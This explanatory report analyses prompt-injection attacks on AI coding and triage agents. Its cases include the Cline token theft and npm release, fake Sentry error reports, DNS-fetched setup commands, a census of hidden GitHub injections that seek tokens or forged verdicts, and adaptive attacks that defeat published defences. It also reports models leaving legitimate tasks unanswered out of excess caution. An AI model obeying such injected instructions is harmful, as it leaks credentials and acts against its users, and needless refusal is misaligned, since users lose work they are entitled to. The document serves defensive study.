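2. Save altered components under the names that the nightly release job looks for.
3. Wait for the nightly job to load those components and run the attacker's code.
4. Copy the publishing tokens from the nightly job to a server the attacker controls.

The triage job's token had only the permissions the job needed, but commands run in the job's shell could also change the cache, and the token's permissions did little to restrict that. According to Willison (2026), in *6th March 2026*, the overlap arose because both jobs stored a folder under the same cache name. By Khan's and Rizwan's accounts, the attack didn't require the triage job to use caching, so removing a caching step from that job would not have helped.

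The stolen tokens would also have worked for Cline's production releases, the versions most people install. The two extension stores tie a token to a publisher, and Cline published its nightly and production extensions under one identity. On npm a token can be limited to one package, but Cline used the same package for both. An attacker who could publish a nightly release could therefore also send an update to all of Cline's users. Cline had recently celebrated five million installs.

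### Seven weeks from the report to the release

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 December 2025 | Cline adds the triage agent |
| 1 January 2026 | Khan reports the flaw through GitHub's private channel and by email |
| 28 January | An unknown account files an issue containing an injection in Cline's repository |
| 31 January to 3 February | The nightly release job fails in an unusual way |
| 9 February | Khan publishes his findings, and Cline removes the triage job within 30 minutes |
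| 10 February | An anonymous sender tells Khan that they hold working tokens for npm and OpenVSX |
| 11 February | Cline tells Khan that it has revoked every old publishing token |
| 17 February | Someone publishes an unauthorised version on npm |

Khan had tried to reach Cline three more times between his report and his disclosure, once by direct message to its chief executive, and received only a ticket number. He also passed on the anonymous sender's claim. Cline replied that it had replaced all its publishing tokens and found no unauthorised releases.

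Cline's staff had deleted the wrong npm token. They checked a management page that listed no active tokens, but that page didn't display the exposed one. Rizwan says Cline replaced the OpenVSX token properly on 9 February, which conflicts with the anonymous claim a day later that it still worked. Nobody has published a test that would settle the point.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the intruder used the surviving token to publish version 2.3.0 of Cline's command-line program. GitHub Advisory Database's *GHSA-9ppg-jx86-fqw7* (2026) records that only the package's settings file had changed. The file now contained a script that installed OpenClaw, an unrelated open-source agent. StepSecurity, a company that monitors software packages, flagged the release 14 minutes after it appeared. Cline published a clean version at 11:23 a.m. and deprecated the bad one at 11:30, about eight hours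 after its release.

The figure of about 4,000 downloads also comes from StepSecurity. Likhith (2026) gives it in *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* without explaining how the company counted, and neither Rizwan nor the official advisory gives a number. The figure is plausible, because the security company Socket put Cline's usual traffic at around 90,000 npm downloads a week, or nearly 4,300 in eight hours.

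The number of affected machines was probably lower than the download count, because the count may include repeat downloads, as with postmark-mcp, and some computers block installation scripts. Deprecating a version adds a warning but leaves it available, and *Supply Chain Attack Targeting Cline Installs OpenClaw* (Plate, 2026) reports that people could still download it the next day. A count made on 18 February may therefore include downloads by researchers.

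OpenClaw isn't malware, and the official advisory rates the incident as low severity. Likhith considers OpenClaw dangerous to install without permission, because it can run commands, read stored passwords and keep running after someone removes Cline. He cites a serious flaw in versions before 2026.1.29. But the script requested the latest version, which in mid-February should have included the fix. No published evidence shows the intruder contacting any of the installed copies.

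Rizwan says flatly that nobody accessed or stole user data. Cline's comparison of files supports his statement that the package contained no malicious code, but it can't show what happened on users' computers after OpenClaw was installed.

### How the intruder probably got in

Khan demonstrated the injection and the installation. He worked out the cache attack and the theft of tokens from Cline's configuration and his earlier research on GitHub's cache, but did not carry them out against Cline.

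Someone else attacked the real repository before Khan published his disclosure on 9 February. In *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* (2026), the security researcher Michael Bargury describes recovering a deleted issue from GH Archive, a public record of GitHub activity. The issue was filed on 28 January by an account whose name imitated GitHub's automation. Its title closely resembled ones that Khan had tried in his test copy of the repository, which was public at the time. Bargury concludes that the intruder found the method there, so Khan's tests may well have prompted the attack.

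The recovered issue shows an attempt to make the agent install a malicious package, but not whether the agent complied. Bargury could not recover the scripts the package would have fetched.

The nightly job began failing three days later. In several runs, a clean-up step ended without any output, which Khan recognised as a sign of Cacheract, a tool he had published to demonstrate cache attacks. He says this step very rarely fails for ordinary reasons, so the failures are good evidence that someone had tampered with the cache. But a failed step can also mean that the attack misfired, so these runs alone don't prove that the tokens leaked. Khan calls the triage agent "the most obvious path" into the cache but leaves open whether the intruder used it.

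Cline has confirmed which token published the February release. Rizwan explains how an attacker could have obtained it through the triage agent, but cites no log of anyone doing so. Snyk says an unknown actor exploited the flaw. Bargury's report attributes the whole attack to the January account with high confidence, but cites no record connecting that account to the release. The *Claude Code transcript* (2026) of his investigation, from the day before he published, lists as an open question whether the account made the release or a third party had obtained the tokens.

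The triage agent is still the most likely entry point. Anyone could reach it, someone tried exactly this attack on it, and signs of a poisoned cache appeared within days. Cline could help confirm this by publishing the logs of the January triage runs, which should record whether the agent ran the installation command.

The intruder's motive is even less certain. The same account had been testing a different kind of attack on a New Relic repository, and Bargury thinks the account belonged to a bug hunter who wanted to prove a point. The harmless change to the package fits that explanation, although a bug hunter could have proved the point without installing an agent on strangers' computers.

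### Which remedy would have broken the chain

If the intruder followed the route Khan described, any one of four changes would have prevented the February release, but some would have left the intruder able to do more than others.

| Change, made on its own | Stage it would have blocked | What the intruder could still have done |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the triage agent's shell and file-writing tools | Installing the package | Influence the agent's replies, or leak what it could read through a web request |
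| Stop the nightly release job from using the cache | Moving from the triage job to the release job | Run code in the triage job and steal the key for Anthropic's models |
| Use separate publishing identities and packages for nightly releases | Using a nightly token for a production release | Publish a malicious nightly version |
| Revoke the correct npm token on 9 February | Publishing on 17 February | Publish to any of the three stores before 9 February |

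Cline would have lost very little by removing the shell. Khan says that the agent needed only to read files and run a few GitHub commands, and a harness can allow those commands without providing a general shell. He would also remove the file-writing tools, which is sensible because many written files later run as programs. These changes could have prevented the February release only if the intruder got in through the triage agent.

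Removing the cache from the release job doesn't depend on that assumption, because it would have stopped a poisoned cache from reaching the tokens no matter who had poisoned it. Each build would have taken a few minutes longer, a delay Cline could easily have accepted for a job that runs once a night and sends software to other people's computers.

Separate credentials would have taken more work, because Cline would have needed a second publisher identity on the extension stores and a second package on npm. Users of the nightly version would still have been exposed, though there are presumably far fewer of them.

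Revoking the right token was the last chance to stop the attack, and the least reliable. If the tokens leaked by 3 February, the intruder had almost a week to use all three, including those for the editor extension. Cline's audit found no unauthorised releases from that period, so the intruder either chose not to publish anything or did not yet have the tokens. Cline now checks that old credentials have stopped working.

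Cline told Khan that production releases required a maintainer's approval. This existing safeguard did not help because it applied to Cline's own release process, and someone holding the npm token could upload a package without going through that process.

Since the incident, Cline has published to npm only through GitHub, using credentials that expire quickly, so an attacker can no longer use a stolen token days later. But an attacker running code inside the release job might still be able to publish during that run. The short-lived credentials therefore work best combined with removing the cache, which Cline has also done.

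Snyk recommends keeping issue titles out of prompts, by analogy with SQL injection. This would have blocked the title Khan used, but a triage agent has to read issues to sort them, and an attacker could put the same request in the issue body.

Cline removed the agent. Rizwan says that any replacement will have no shell and only read-only access, so a person would have to post its replies. He writes that giving a model a shell while it processes untrusted input in a CI workflow is "functionally equivalent to giving every GitHub user shell access". That is slightly too strong, because the attacker still has to get the model to follow the injected instructions, but Khan's tests suggest that this was easy. Other projects' triage agents have faced similar attacks.

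### Agentjacking and a repository without visible malware

A coding agent on a developer's own computer is harder to protect in this way, because running commands is a large part of its job. Two demonstrations from June 2026 used such agents:

| Case | Source of the text | Command obtained | Authority it ran with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cline | Title of a GitHub issue | Install a package | The triage job, with access to the shared cache |
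| Agentjacking | Fake error report, read through Sentry's MCP server | Install a package | The developer's account |
| 0DIN's repository | Setup notes and an error message | Run a setup program | The developer's account |

Sentry is a service that collects error reports from websites and apps. Websites that use it include a public key in their page code so that visitors' browsers can submit reports, but anyone can copy the key and submit a false report. Tenet Security's *A Fake Bug Report Hijacks Your AI Coding Agent* (2026) describes how an attacker can include a false "Resolution" in such a report. When a developer asks an agent to fix the errors in Sentry, the agent reads the false resolution and installs the attacker's package. The package runs with the developer's privileges, so the attacker can look for cloud keys and GitHub tokens on the same machine.

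Muncaster (2026), in *New “Agentjacking” Attacks Could Hijack AI Coding Agents*, reports that Tenet, which sells security for AI agents, succeeded 85 percent of the time across popular agents including Claude Code, Cursor and Codex. He also reports that agents ran the command even when told to ignore untrusted data. He describes more than 100 "real-world targets", but Tenet writes of more than 100 agents acting on false errors "in controlled testing". Neither account makes clear how many attempts the percentage covers. Tenet also found 2,388 organisations whose keys accepted reports from outsiders, though the attack threatens only those whose developers connect an agent to Sentry.

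Mozilla's AI security programme, 0DIN, published the other demonstration on 25 June. Hall and Engelbrecht (2026), in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, asked Claude Code to get a newly downloaded project running. The project failed to start, and its error message named a setup command, as many genuine projects do. Claude Code ran the command, which fetched a line of text from DNS, the internet's directory of names, and executed it. This gave the researchers a remote shell under the developer's account. eWeek's *Clean GitHub Repo Attack Exposes AI Coding Agent Risk* (2026) describes the work as a proof of concept, and the researchers report no success rate.

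The final command is never in the repository, so Hall and Engelbrecht say that no scanner or human reviewer would catch the attack. But the repository does contain a short setup script that fetches text and executes it, and a careful reviewer could object to that without knowing what the text would be. A developer who followed the setup notes by hand would also have lost control of the machine. The agent made a difference by carrying out the steps quickly, before anyone had read the script.

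The researchers want agents to show users everything a setup command will run, including anything it downloads. That would help with scripts already on the machine. Downloaded text is harder to check because the attacker can change the DNS record after the agent displays the text and before the program fetches it again. To keep unseen text from running, the harness would have to run the exact text it showed the user or use a sandbox to stop the program from fetching anything else.

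## Attacks found in a census of public GitHub text

Most of the attacks described so far were demonstrations, in which researchers chose the target and wrote the hostile text themselves. These show what can happen to an agent, but not how often strangers try. In *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026) looked for attempts already posted on GitHub by searching about 145 million issues, pull requests, comments and README files (projects' introductory pages) for text that people don't see but agents receive.

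Most of this text was in HTML comments, the hiding place used in the Azure DevOps attack. The web page doesn't display these comments, but they stay in the raw text that most agents read.

### Searching for concealment instead of phrases

Nakibly and Babo searched a month of GitHub text for 3,721 phrases typical of injections, such as orders to ignore earlier instructions. After they removed the output of AI review tools and text by repository owners, 123 matches remained, and 116 of those were false alarms. Many were ordinary English, such as "return exactly", and others were tests of injection detectors or security reports that quoted an attack. A phrase list also misses attacks that use other wording or other languages.

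They therefore looked for hidden text of any kind and then worked out what it was for. The table shows how many issues, pull requests and comments remained after each step.

| Step | Items remaining |
|---|---|
| Collect issues, pull requests and comments | 142,716,078 |
| Keep those with hidden text, apart from known markers left by ordinary software | 4,902,477 |
| A fast model, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna, flags text that may address an AI agent | 34,448 |
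| A stronger model, gpt-5.6-terra, checks those with more context | 13,141 |
| Remove text copied from the project's own templates | 5,251 |
| Review every remaining item by hand | 2,281 |

The template check matters because many projects supply a template for new issues and pull requests. GitHub copies the template, including any hidden guidance, into each new item, so the guidance looks as if the contributor wrote it. Template text made up 60 percent of what the stronger model had kept.

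In the manual review, Nakibly and Babo read each item in full, along with the repository and sometimes its code. They discarded false alarms, owners' tests of their own agents, clearly labelled, harmless security tests, and markers that no AI system reads.

The models were particularly bad at recognising attacks. Of the items that reached manual review, the stronger model had labelled 1,019 as attacks, but only 32 were. Another 11 real attacks carried a milder label. Relying on the attack label alone would have produced about 31 false alarms for every real attack found and missed about a quarter of the attacks.

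### What the 43 attacks tried to do

The 2,281 findings came from 435 repositories, a rate of about 16 per million items. Few of them were hostile:

| Purpose of the hidden text | Findings | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate a project's own agents | 1,519 | 67% | An agent's note that it has taken an issue |
| Steer what an AI tool writes | 374 | 16% | A request that Copilot write its review in Japanese |
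| Restrict or expose agents | 345 | 15% | A rule that only a person may fill in part of a form |
| Attack someone else's agent | 43 | 2% | A false instruction to reveal an access token |

Nakibly and Babo count hidden text as an attack if it tries to make another party's agent act against that party, regardless of who wrote the text. They found one such attack in every 3.3 million items.

Nineteen of the attacks sought secrets, usually access tokens or passwords the agent could reach. The most elaborate was in an issue filed with Google's Gemini CLI project in July 2026. The visible text was an ordinary bug report about keys containing special characters. Hidden text claimed that the agent that looks for duplicate issues was in a maintenance mode, and told it to use its shell to store the job's GitHub token in disguised form. A later step that printed the agent's results could then have exposed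 the token publicly.

In sixteen attacks, the attacker tried to get the agent to do an extra task. Eleven of these came from one account, which filed the same issue in eleven of its own repositories on a single day. The issue required any agent fixing it to first star the account's projects and follow the account. In another attack, a feature request for a small Discord game, the requester asked the coding agent to add a secret rule awarding them a million points.

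The other eight attacks tried to forge the agent's verdict. One issue in a Microsoft repository contained a false note that the report had already passed review and an instruction for the triage agent to output the values that would let the report through.

Of the 43 attacks, 24 addressed a specific agent that the project ran, most often one that sorts new issues. Nine of those named the agent's tools or output fields, so the attackers had probably read the project's workflow files. Nineteen of the 43 targeted repositories belonging to Microsoft, Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, GitHub or Elastic, which is more than half of the total if the eleven copies from one account are counted as a single attack.

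Some of the people who posted these attacks may have been researchers or bug bounty hunters. Six attacks sent data to services that security testers often use to confirm that an instruction worked, and the typical account was 2.8 years old when it posted. Nakibly and Babo count such tests as attacks because the services can receive real secrets and because anyone can claim to be testing. The target also can't tell a test from a malicious attack at the time, as the uncertainty about the Cline intruder's motive showed.

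On 10 November 2026, 34 of the 43 attacks were still online with their hidden text intact. The account behind the eleven identical issues had removed seven of them, and only one targeted project had deleted an attack. Some maintainers had closed the issues, but an agent can still read a closed issue. An agent connected to one of these projects next year could therefore encounter an attack written for an earlier agent.

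README files contained very few attacks. Among the two million most-starred repositories, Nakibly and Babo found four, consisting of two texts that each appeared in a repository and a renamed copy of it. In one text, a project's lead developer had hidden an encoded instruction to buy the project's tokens. They found none in another 250,000 README files from newly created repositories. This makes sense, because maintainers write READMEs for visitors, and few maintainers want to attack their own users. Anyone can file an issue, however, and the agent that reads it often holds the project's credentials.

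### Hidden notes between a project's own agents

The largest category, which Nakibly and Babo had not expected, consisted of 178 projects where agents or maintainers used HTML comments to leave instructions and records for the project's own AI tools. In one system, several agents look for issues to work on. To claim an issue, an agent posts its name and the time in an HTML comment, waits eight seconds and rereads the thread. If two agents have claimed the issue, the one with the earlier claim gets it.

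The rate of such notes in new issues and pull requests grew fivefold between June and September 2026, from 1.9 to 10.1 per million, while attacks showed no clear trend. The five largest projects hold 56 percent of the notes. But the number of projects with such notes in new issues and pull requests also rose, from 11 to 69, so the growth didn't come only from a few busy projects posting more.

Project insiders and their bots wrote nearly all of these notes, but the format is public, and a note is only text, not a capability, like the file names in Hardy's compiler story. Anyone who can comment on an issue can copy a note, change the details and post it. If the program or model that reads the note doesn't check who posted it, a stranger can claim an issue, redirect an agent or record a false approval. Nakibly and Babo found 47 notes in 10 projects that recorded an approval, a readiness to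 merge or a skipped check, the ones an attacker would have most reason to forge.

Nakibly and Babo did not examine whether the readers check authorship, so nobody yet knows how many of the 10 projects are vulnerable. They also saw no attack that copied a marker a project really used. The false note in the Microsoft repository used a format its author had invented. They recommend that projects using such notes accept them only from trusted accounts, and record approvals as labels or status checks that only maintainers can set.

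### Replaying the attacks on five models

To estimate whether the attacks could work, Nakibly and Babo replayed all 43 offline. They gave each model the title and raw text of the item, a short system prompt for the kind of agent the attack targeted, and four mock tools for running a command, reading a file, adding labels and posting a comment. They recorded which calls the model requested in a single response, but did not execute them.

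They also ran every item with its HTML comments removed, which made 430 runs in all. A response counted as compliance only if the model took the attacker's action when the hidden text was present and did not take it when the text was removed. This excluded actions that the visible task would explain. One of the models sorted the responses. The researchers then checked by hand every response it had labelled as compliant and searched the others for traces of the attacker's commands.

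| Model | Carried out all or part of the attack | Gave no answer | Pointed out the injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 8 | 0 | 3 |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0 | 16 | 24 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 22 | 0 |

Four of the five models never complied. The smallest and fastest, gpt-5.6-luna, followed 8 of the 43 attacks (19 percent), seven of which were aimed at triage agents. A small, fast model is a natural choice for an agent that runs on every new issue, so the most exposed agents may often use the most susceptible models.

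Luna followed four of the eight attacks meant to forge a verdict and four of the 19 meant to steal secrets. Removing shell access, as Cline has promised to do for any future triage agent, would help against theft but much less against forgery, because a triage agent must be able to add labels and the forgers wanted only the wrong label. Nakibly and Babo therefore advise that a model's verdict should never open a security gate by itself.

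The Claude models' resistance also left legitimate tasks undone, because Opus returned nothing in 22 of 43 runs and Sonnet in 16. After the researchers removed the hidden text, Opus still returned nothing in 6 runs and Sonnet in 4, which suggests that the visible text alone sometimes caused the refusal. Leaving an issue unsorted does little harm if the attacker filed it. It would be more harmful if a stranger could stop an agent from reviewing someone else's pull request by commenting on it, but the experiment did not test this.

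Zero successes in 43 attacks is limited evidence of safety. Even if the attacks were independent trials, a model that follows 6 percent of such attacks would have a 7 percent chance of following none of the 43. The eleven near-identical issues make the effective sample smaller. The attacks were also written for other agents, and an adaptive attack, designed against the defence in place, could do better. On the other hand, the researchers wrote their own system prompts, and a real project's harness might block calls that the mocks accepted.

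### Removing HTML comments

No model carried out any of the attacks when the HTML comments were removed. Nakibly and Babo conclude that this filter works against the attacks they observed. But in issues and pull requests, they searched only the text in HTML comments, so removing the comments necessarily removed every attack. The result doesn't show whether the filter works against other attacks.

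Some agents already have such a filter. GitHub says it doesn't pass HTML comments in issues or pull request comments to its Copilot cloud agent. Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection engineering for attackers* (2025) confirms that GitHub removed them from issues, but notes that its formatting language offers other ways to hide text. The filter may also have had gaps. Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection* describes an attack by the security researcher Aonan Guan in which an HTML comment in an issue still reached GitHub's Copilot agent.

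Removing every hidden comment also removes harmless ones, such as the notes that projects leave for their own agents and reviewers' language settings. Nakibly and Babo would instead remove only hidden text from outsiders and keep what the project's members and bots wrote. GitHub applies a similar filter to visible text, since its cloud agent never receives comments from people without write access to the repository. But the agent still receives an issue filed by a stranger when a maintainer assigns it, and the visible part of that issue can also contain an injection.

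### Attacks outside the count

The largest gap in the census is visible attacks. Nakibly and Babo's rules would have excluded the hostile issue filed with Cline in January 2026 because its instruction was in the title. Their search also did not cover instructions in code, commit messages or agents' instruction files.

An attacker often does not need to hide the text. Help Net Security's *Hidden instructions in README files can make AI agents leak data* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers disguised a harmful step as normal setup advice in 500 README files. Agents sent private data to an outside server in up to 85 percent of tests. Fifteen people each reviewed three of the documents, and none identified the harmful step.

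Nakibly and Babo collected every public issue and pull request created from June to September 2026, about 95 million items. For earlier months, and for all comments, they relied on GH Archive, which by August 2026 held only about 2 percent of the issues they had collected. They found no attacks in comments, but they saw too few comments to conclude that such attacks are rare. The overall attack rate doesn't depend much on the archive, because the complete four-month collection contained 32 attacks, or one in 3 million items.

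The first filter may also have missed attacks. It used gpt-5.6-luna, which later followed 8 of the 43, and an injection could in principle make the filter classify a text as harmless. The researchers marked the hidden text as data and told the model not to follow it, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

Nakibly and Babo did not establish whether any live agent followed the instructions in any of the 43 attacks, and some of the texts may never have reached an agent.

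### Injections on the open web

*Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) made a similar search of the open web and reported about 15,300 injections across 1.2 billion web addresses. Nakibly and Babo put this at about 13 per million pages, close to their own rate of 16. However, 3,312 of the injections came from targeted searches of two other databases. The 1.2 billion addresses contained 12,075, or about 10 per million.

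The two rates also measure different things. Khodayari and colleagues searched for 3,963 typical phrases and checked the matches, so they missed injections with unusual wording. About 70 percent of the injections they found were in places that a browser never displays, such as comments or the technical headers that a server sends with a page. An agent whose browsing tool discards the headers would never receive the injections in them.

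Most website owners who planted injections wanted to disrupt or control the programs that copy their pages. The most common injection told the model to return random numbers, and others forbade the reuse of personal information or asked AI visitors to identify themselves. Of the 15,387 website injections, 13 tried to extract secrets or system prompts. On GitHub, 19 of 2,281 findings sought secrets, about ten times the share. Many agents that read web pages are scrapers with little worth stealing, while GitHub agents often hold tokens.

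Khodayari and colleagues also tested 100 of the injections on 13 models that were summarising the pages. Small models followed as many as 8 percent of the injections when they received the pages as plain text. The rates were lower when the models received the pages' code, partly because some pages were then too long for the models to process. These figures cover summaries only, so they don't measure how often a model would misuse a tool.

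Web injections also tend to persist. Of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier, two thirds had an injection in that copy too. Google searched the web separately and found that malicious injections rose by 32 percent between November 2025 and February 2026, though most were crude and seemed to be pranks or experiments.

### What a low average means for a targeted project

The average of one attack in 3.3 million items covers all of GitHub, including many projects that have no agent to attack. The rate was much higher in the Gemini CLI repository, which received four of the attacks between item number 21,573 in March 2026 and number 28,901 in August. GitHub numbers a repository's issues and pull requests in one sequence, so this is about one attack in 1,800 items, roughly 1,800 times the average. The figure is somewhat inflated because the range starts and ends with an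 attack, but the order of magnitude is clear.

Suppose a project received four such attacks and its triage agent followed each with the 19 percent probability measured for gpt-5.6-luna. The chance that at least one would succeed is 1 − 0.81⁴, or about 57 percent. A real agent's rate could be much higher or lower, but the average shouldn't reassure a project that receives several attacks.

A low attack rate also makes detection laborious on a large scale. A filter that wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless items would raise about 1.4 million false alarms across the 143 million items in the census. In Gemini CLI's 7,300 items it would raise about 73, few enough for maintainers to check over five months. The filter could therefore be worthwhile for a popular project even if it would be useless for GitHub as a whole.

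At the average rate, a small project that receives a thousand items a year would wait about 3,300 years for a hidden attack. But that rate can change quickly, because posting an issue is free and a program can post thousands. *What the GitHub Actions issue-injection campaign means* (Owen, 2026) describes at least 83 posts with hidden commands sent to 61 repositories, most of them within 43 minutes on 1 September. Those commands targeted ordinary workflows that paste text into a shell, so Nakibly and Babo excluded attacks of this kind. The same method would work for injections aimed at agents, and once such a campaign had started, a small project would have no time to remove its triage agent's access to a shell or secrets.

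## How often injections succeed, from AgentDojo to adaptive attacks

Nakibly and Babo replayed real GitHub attacks on five models and tried each attack once. Other attacks, or repeated attempts, could produce very different success rates for the same models. A success rate therefore means little unless the reader knows which attacks the testers used and how many attempts they allowed.

### What AgentDojo measures

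Many of the published figures come from AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues released in 2024. It simulates an agent's work on 97 ordinary user tasks across four suites, Workspace, Slack, Travel and Banking. Each attack test pairs a user task with an injected goal, such as deleting a file from the user's cloud drive or inviting an outsider to a Slack workspace. The attacker's text appears in a tool's output while the agent works on the user's task.

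He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *PIPETTE*, use AgentDojo to report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks the agent completes when nobody attacks it.
- **Utility under attack** is the share of user tasks it completes when a tool result contains an injection.
- **Attack success rate** is the share of attack attempts in which the agent performs the attacker's action.

The attack success rate can mislead on its own, because an agent that stops at anything suspicious resists attacks but completes little of the user's work. In one of He and colleagues' tests on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, a detector called PromptGuard cut the attack success rate from 46 percent to 0.2 percent. But it discarded everything it flagged, including data the agent needed. As a result, utility under attack, a measure of how much of the user's work gets done, fell from 32 to 16 percent.

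An agent can complete both the user's task and the attacker's in the same run, so high utility under attack doesn't show that it is safe either. Under one attack, an undefended 27-billion-parameter model finished 97.5 percent of user tasks and also carried out 70 percent of the injected goals.

### One attempt and many attempts

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds is

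1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each injection attempt has a 1 percent chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once. A vendor who reports that its agent resists 99 percent of injections is giving the rate for a single attempt.

Attempts are rarely independent, however. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are vulnerable to 2 percent of attempts and the other half are never vulnerable. The average success rate is still 1 percent, but the chance that at least one of 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task succeeds is only 43 percent, and more attempts can't raise it above 50 percent. The formula therefore overstates the risk whenever the success rate varies between tasks. It understates the risk if the attacker learns from failed attempts.

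Anthropic's results for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, show that the formula can't reliably predict the success rate over many attempts from the rate for one. VentureBeat reports that when the model operated a computer through its graphical interface, attacks succeeded 17.8 percent of the time with one attempt and 78.6 percent of the time within 200. If the attempts had been independent, the rate would have reached 78.6 percent after eight. Some scenarios were probably much harder to attack than others, so most of the later attempts added little.

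### Defences in the model and beside it

The simplest model-level defences change the prompt. Spotlighting, which Microsoft's Azure DevOps server uses, marks untrusted content. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the attacker's text doesn't come last. In He and colleagues' tests of five fixed attacks on Qwen3-4B, spotlighting lowered the average success rate from 33 to 29 percent, and sandwiching lowered it to 17 percent. Spotlighting barely helped against an attack that imitated the markers of a chat conversation.

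Developers can also train the model itself, for example to rank instructions by source (an instruction hierarchy). SecAlign uses preference optimisation. Its trainers write two answers to an input that contains an injection, one that does the user's task and one that obeys the injection, and train the model to make the first more likely. An earlier method, StruQ, trains the model only on correct answers.

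Detectors are separate programs that examine text before the agent acts on it. Most are small classifiers trained on examples of harmless and hostile text. DataSentinel instead prompts a model to repeat a secret key and ignore the text that follows. If the model fails to repeat the key, DataSentinel flags the text as containing an instruction. MELON runs the agent a second time, replacing the user's request with a harmless request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool call in both runs, the call probably came from the tool results.

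These defences work well against attacks like the ones their developers anticipated. Meta-SecAlign is a version of SecAlign for agents, and its developers reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2 percent of the time.

### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Attacker Moves Second* that testing a defence only on fixed attacks reveals little about how well it works, because a real attacker can study the defence first. They attacked 12 published defences. Ten target prompt injection, and the other two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to misuse the model.

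All of their attacks followed the same loop. The attacker proposes some texts, scores how close each one comes to success, keeps the best and uses them to write the next batch. The researchers ran this loop in four ways:

- Gradient methods use the model's internal calculations to find which changes in wording would help, and they proved unreliable.
- Reinforcement learning trains a language model to write better attacks from the scores it receives.
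- The search method has a language model rewrite the most promising texts over many generations, as in a breeding programme.
- More than 500 people took part in an online contest to write attacks by hand.

For each defence, the researchers picked the method they thought most likely to work. The table gives the automated results for the ten injection defences.

| Defence | Result before adaptation | Result after adaptation |
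|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching | As low as 1% | Above 95% for both |
| Meta-SecAlign | 2% | 96% |
| StruQ | Not comparable | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor (detectors) | Not comparable | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard (detector) | Not comparable | 71% |
| DataSentinel | Missed almost no attacks | Model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy |
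| MELON | Not comparable | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew how MELON worked |

These rows come from tests with different tasks and models, so they can't be used to rank the defences. StruQ, for example, only tested whether an attacker could make the model print a certain phrase, which is easier than making an agent misuse a tool.

The attacks that beat the detectors often looked like routine office instructions. One told the agent that company policy required it to delete a tracking file whenever it rescheduled a meeting. A classifier strict enough to flag that sentence would also flag many real company policies. Nasr and colleagues still recommend detectors as one layer of defense among others, because they stop crude attacks and are easy to install.

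On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search method succeeded in 69 percent, while the contest's human participants together succeeded in all of them.

These attackers had advantages that a stranger filing a GitHub issue would lack. Some could see a detector's confidence score after each attempt, and the researchers put no practical limit on computing power. They were testing whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. Real attacks on such an agent therefore wouldn't necessarily succeed 96 percent of the time, but the result shows that the earlier figure of 2 percent was almost useless as a measure of the risk from a determined attacker.

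Zhan, Fang and colleagues had reported similar results earlier in 2025 in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, bypassing eight defences with success rates above 50 percent for each. In the workshop paper *Locks Tested Without Burglars*, coding assistants such as Claude Code read the code of DataSentinel, MELON and a third defence, found the hidden prompts and wrote adaptive attacks that raised success rates by up to 50 to 60 percent. An attacker who can get a defence's code may no longer need much expertise to defeat it.

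### A live machine with test accounts

AgentDojo simulates its mailboxes and bank accounts. For *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) installed OpenClaw on a rented server in spring 2026 and gave it working test accounts on Gmail, WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack, and a cryptocurrency wallet with a small balance. They counted an attack as successful only if the injected text influenced the agent and the attacker achieved their goal. Where a goal had a visible effect, they checked for it in places such as sent mail and transaction records.

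The researchers ran the benchmark's 169 attacks on Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex, GLM-5, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and between 10.7 and 29.6 percent succeeded, depending on the model. These rates combine attacks delivered by very different routes. Of the 169 attacks, 150 used emails, local documents or web pages, 15 used messages in group chats, and 4 used links to malicious code repositories. The group-chat attacks succeeded on every model.

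The most resistant model's 10.7 percent corresponds to 18 successful attacks. If those include all 15 group-chat attacks, only 3 of the other 154 succeeded, or about 2 percent. On the same assumption, 35 of the 154 succeeded against the least resistant model, or 23 percent. The relative gap between the models would then be much wider than in the totals, and group chat would account for most of the more resistant model's failures.

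In the group-chat attacks, a stranger asked the agent to do something, such as transfer money. Zhao and colleagues note that a harness may pass such a message to the model in a role meant for instructions. Training a model to obey its user over its tools doesn't help if the harness presents the stranger as a user. The owner would do better to have the harness accept requests only from approved accounts, though the agent would then ignore most people in the group.

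All 169 attacks were fixed in advance, so LivePI doesn't measure what an adaptive attacker could do to these models.

### Where the 96 percent in *The Framing Gap* comes from

A small change of wording may be enough for an attack to succeed without hundreds of automated attempts. In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) gave a simple agent a fake secret, told it to protect the secret and asked it to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to send the secret to an outside address. With ten kinds of openly worded attack, GPT-4o leaked nothing in 200 trials. They then presented the same leak as a technical formality, such as a checksum or a configuration value that the summary had to include. Across eight variants, GPT-4o leaked the secret in 64 of 160 trials, and two variants worked every time.

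Rahman and Kim conclude that an attacker who tries three wordings of one known trick succeeds about 96 percent of the time. They base this on five paraphrases of the checksum attack, each tested ten times, which succeeded 52 percent of the time on average. With three independent attempts at that rate, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.48³, or 89 percent, so the average does not account for the 96 percent figure.

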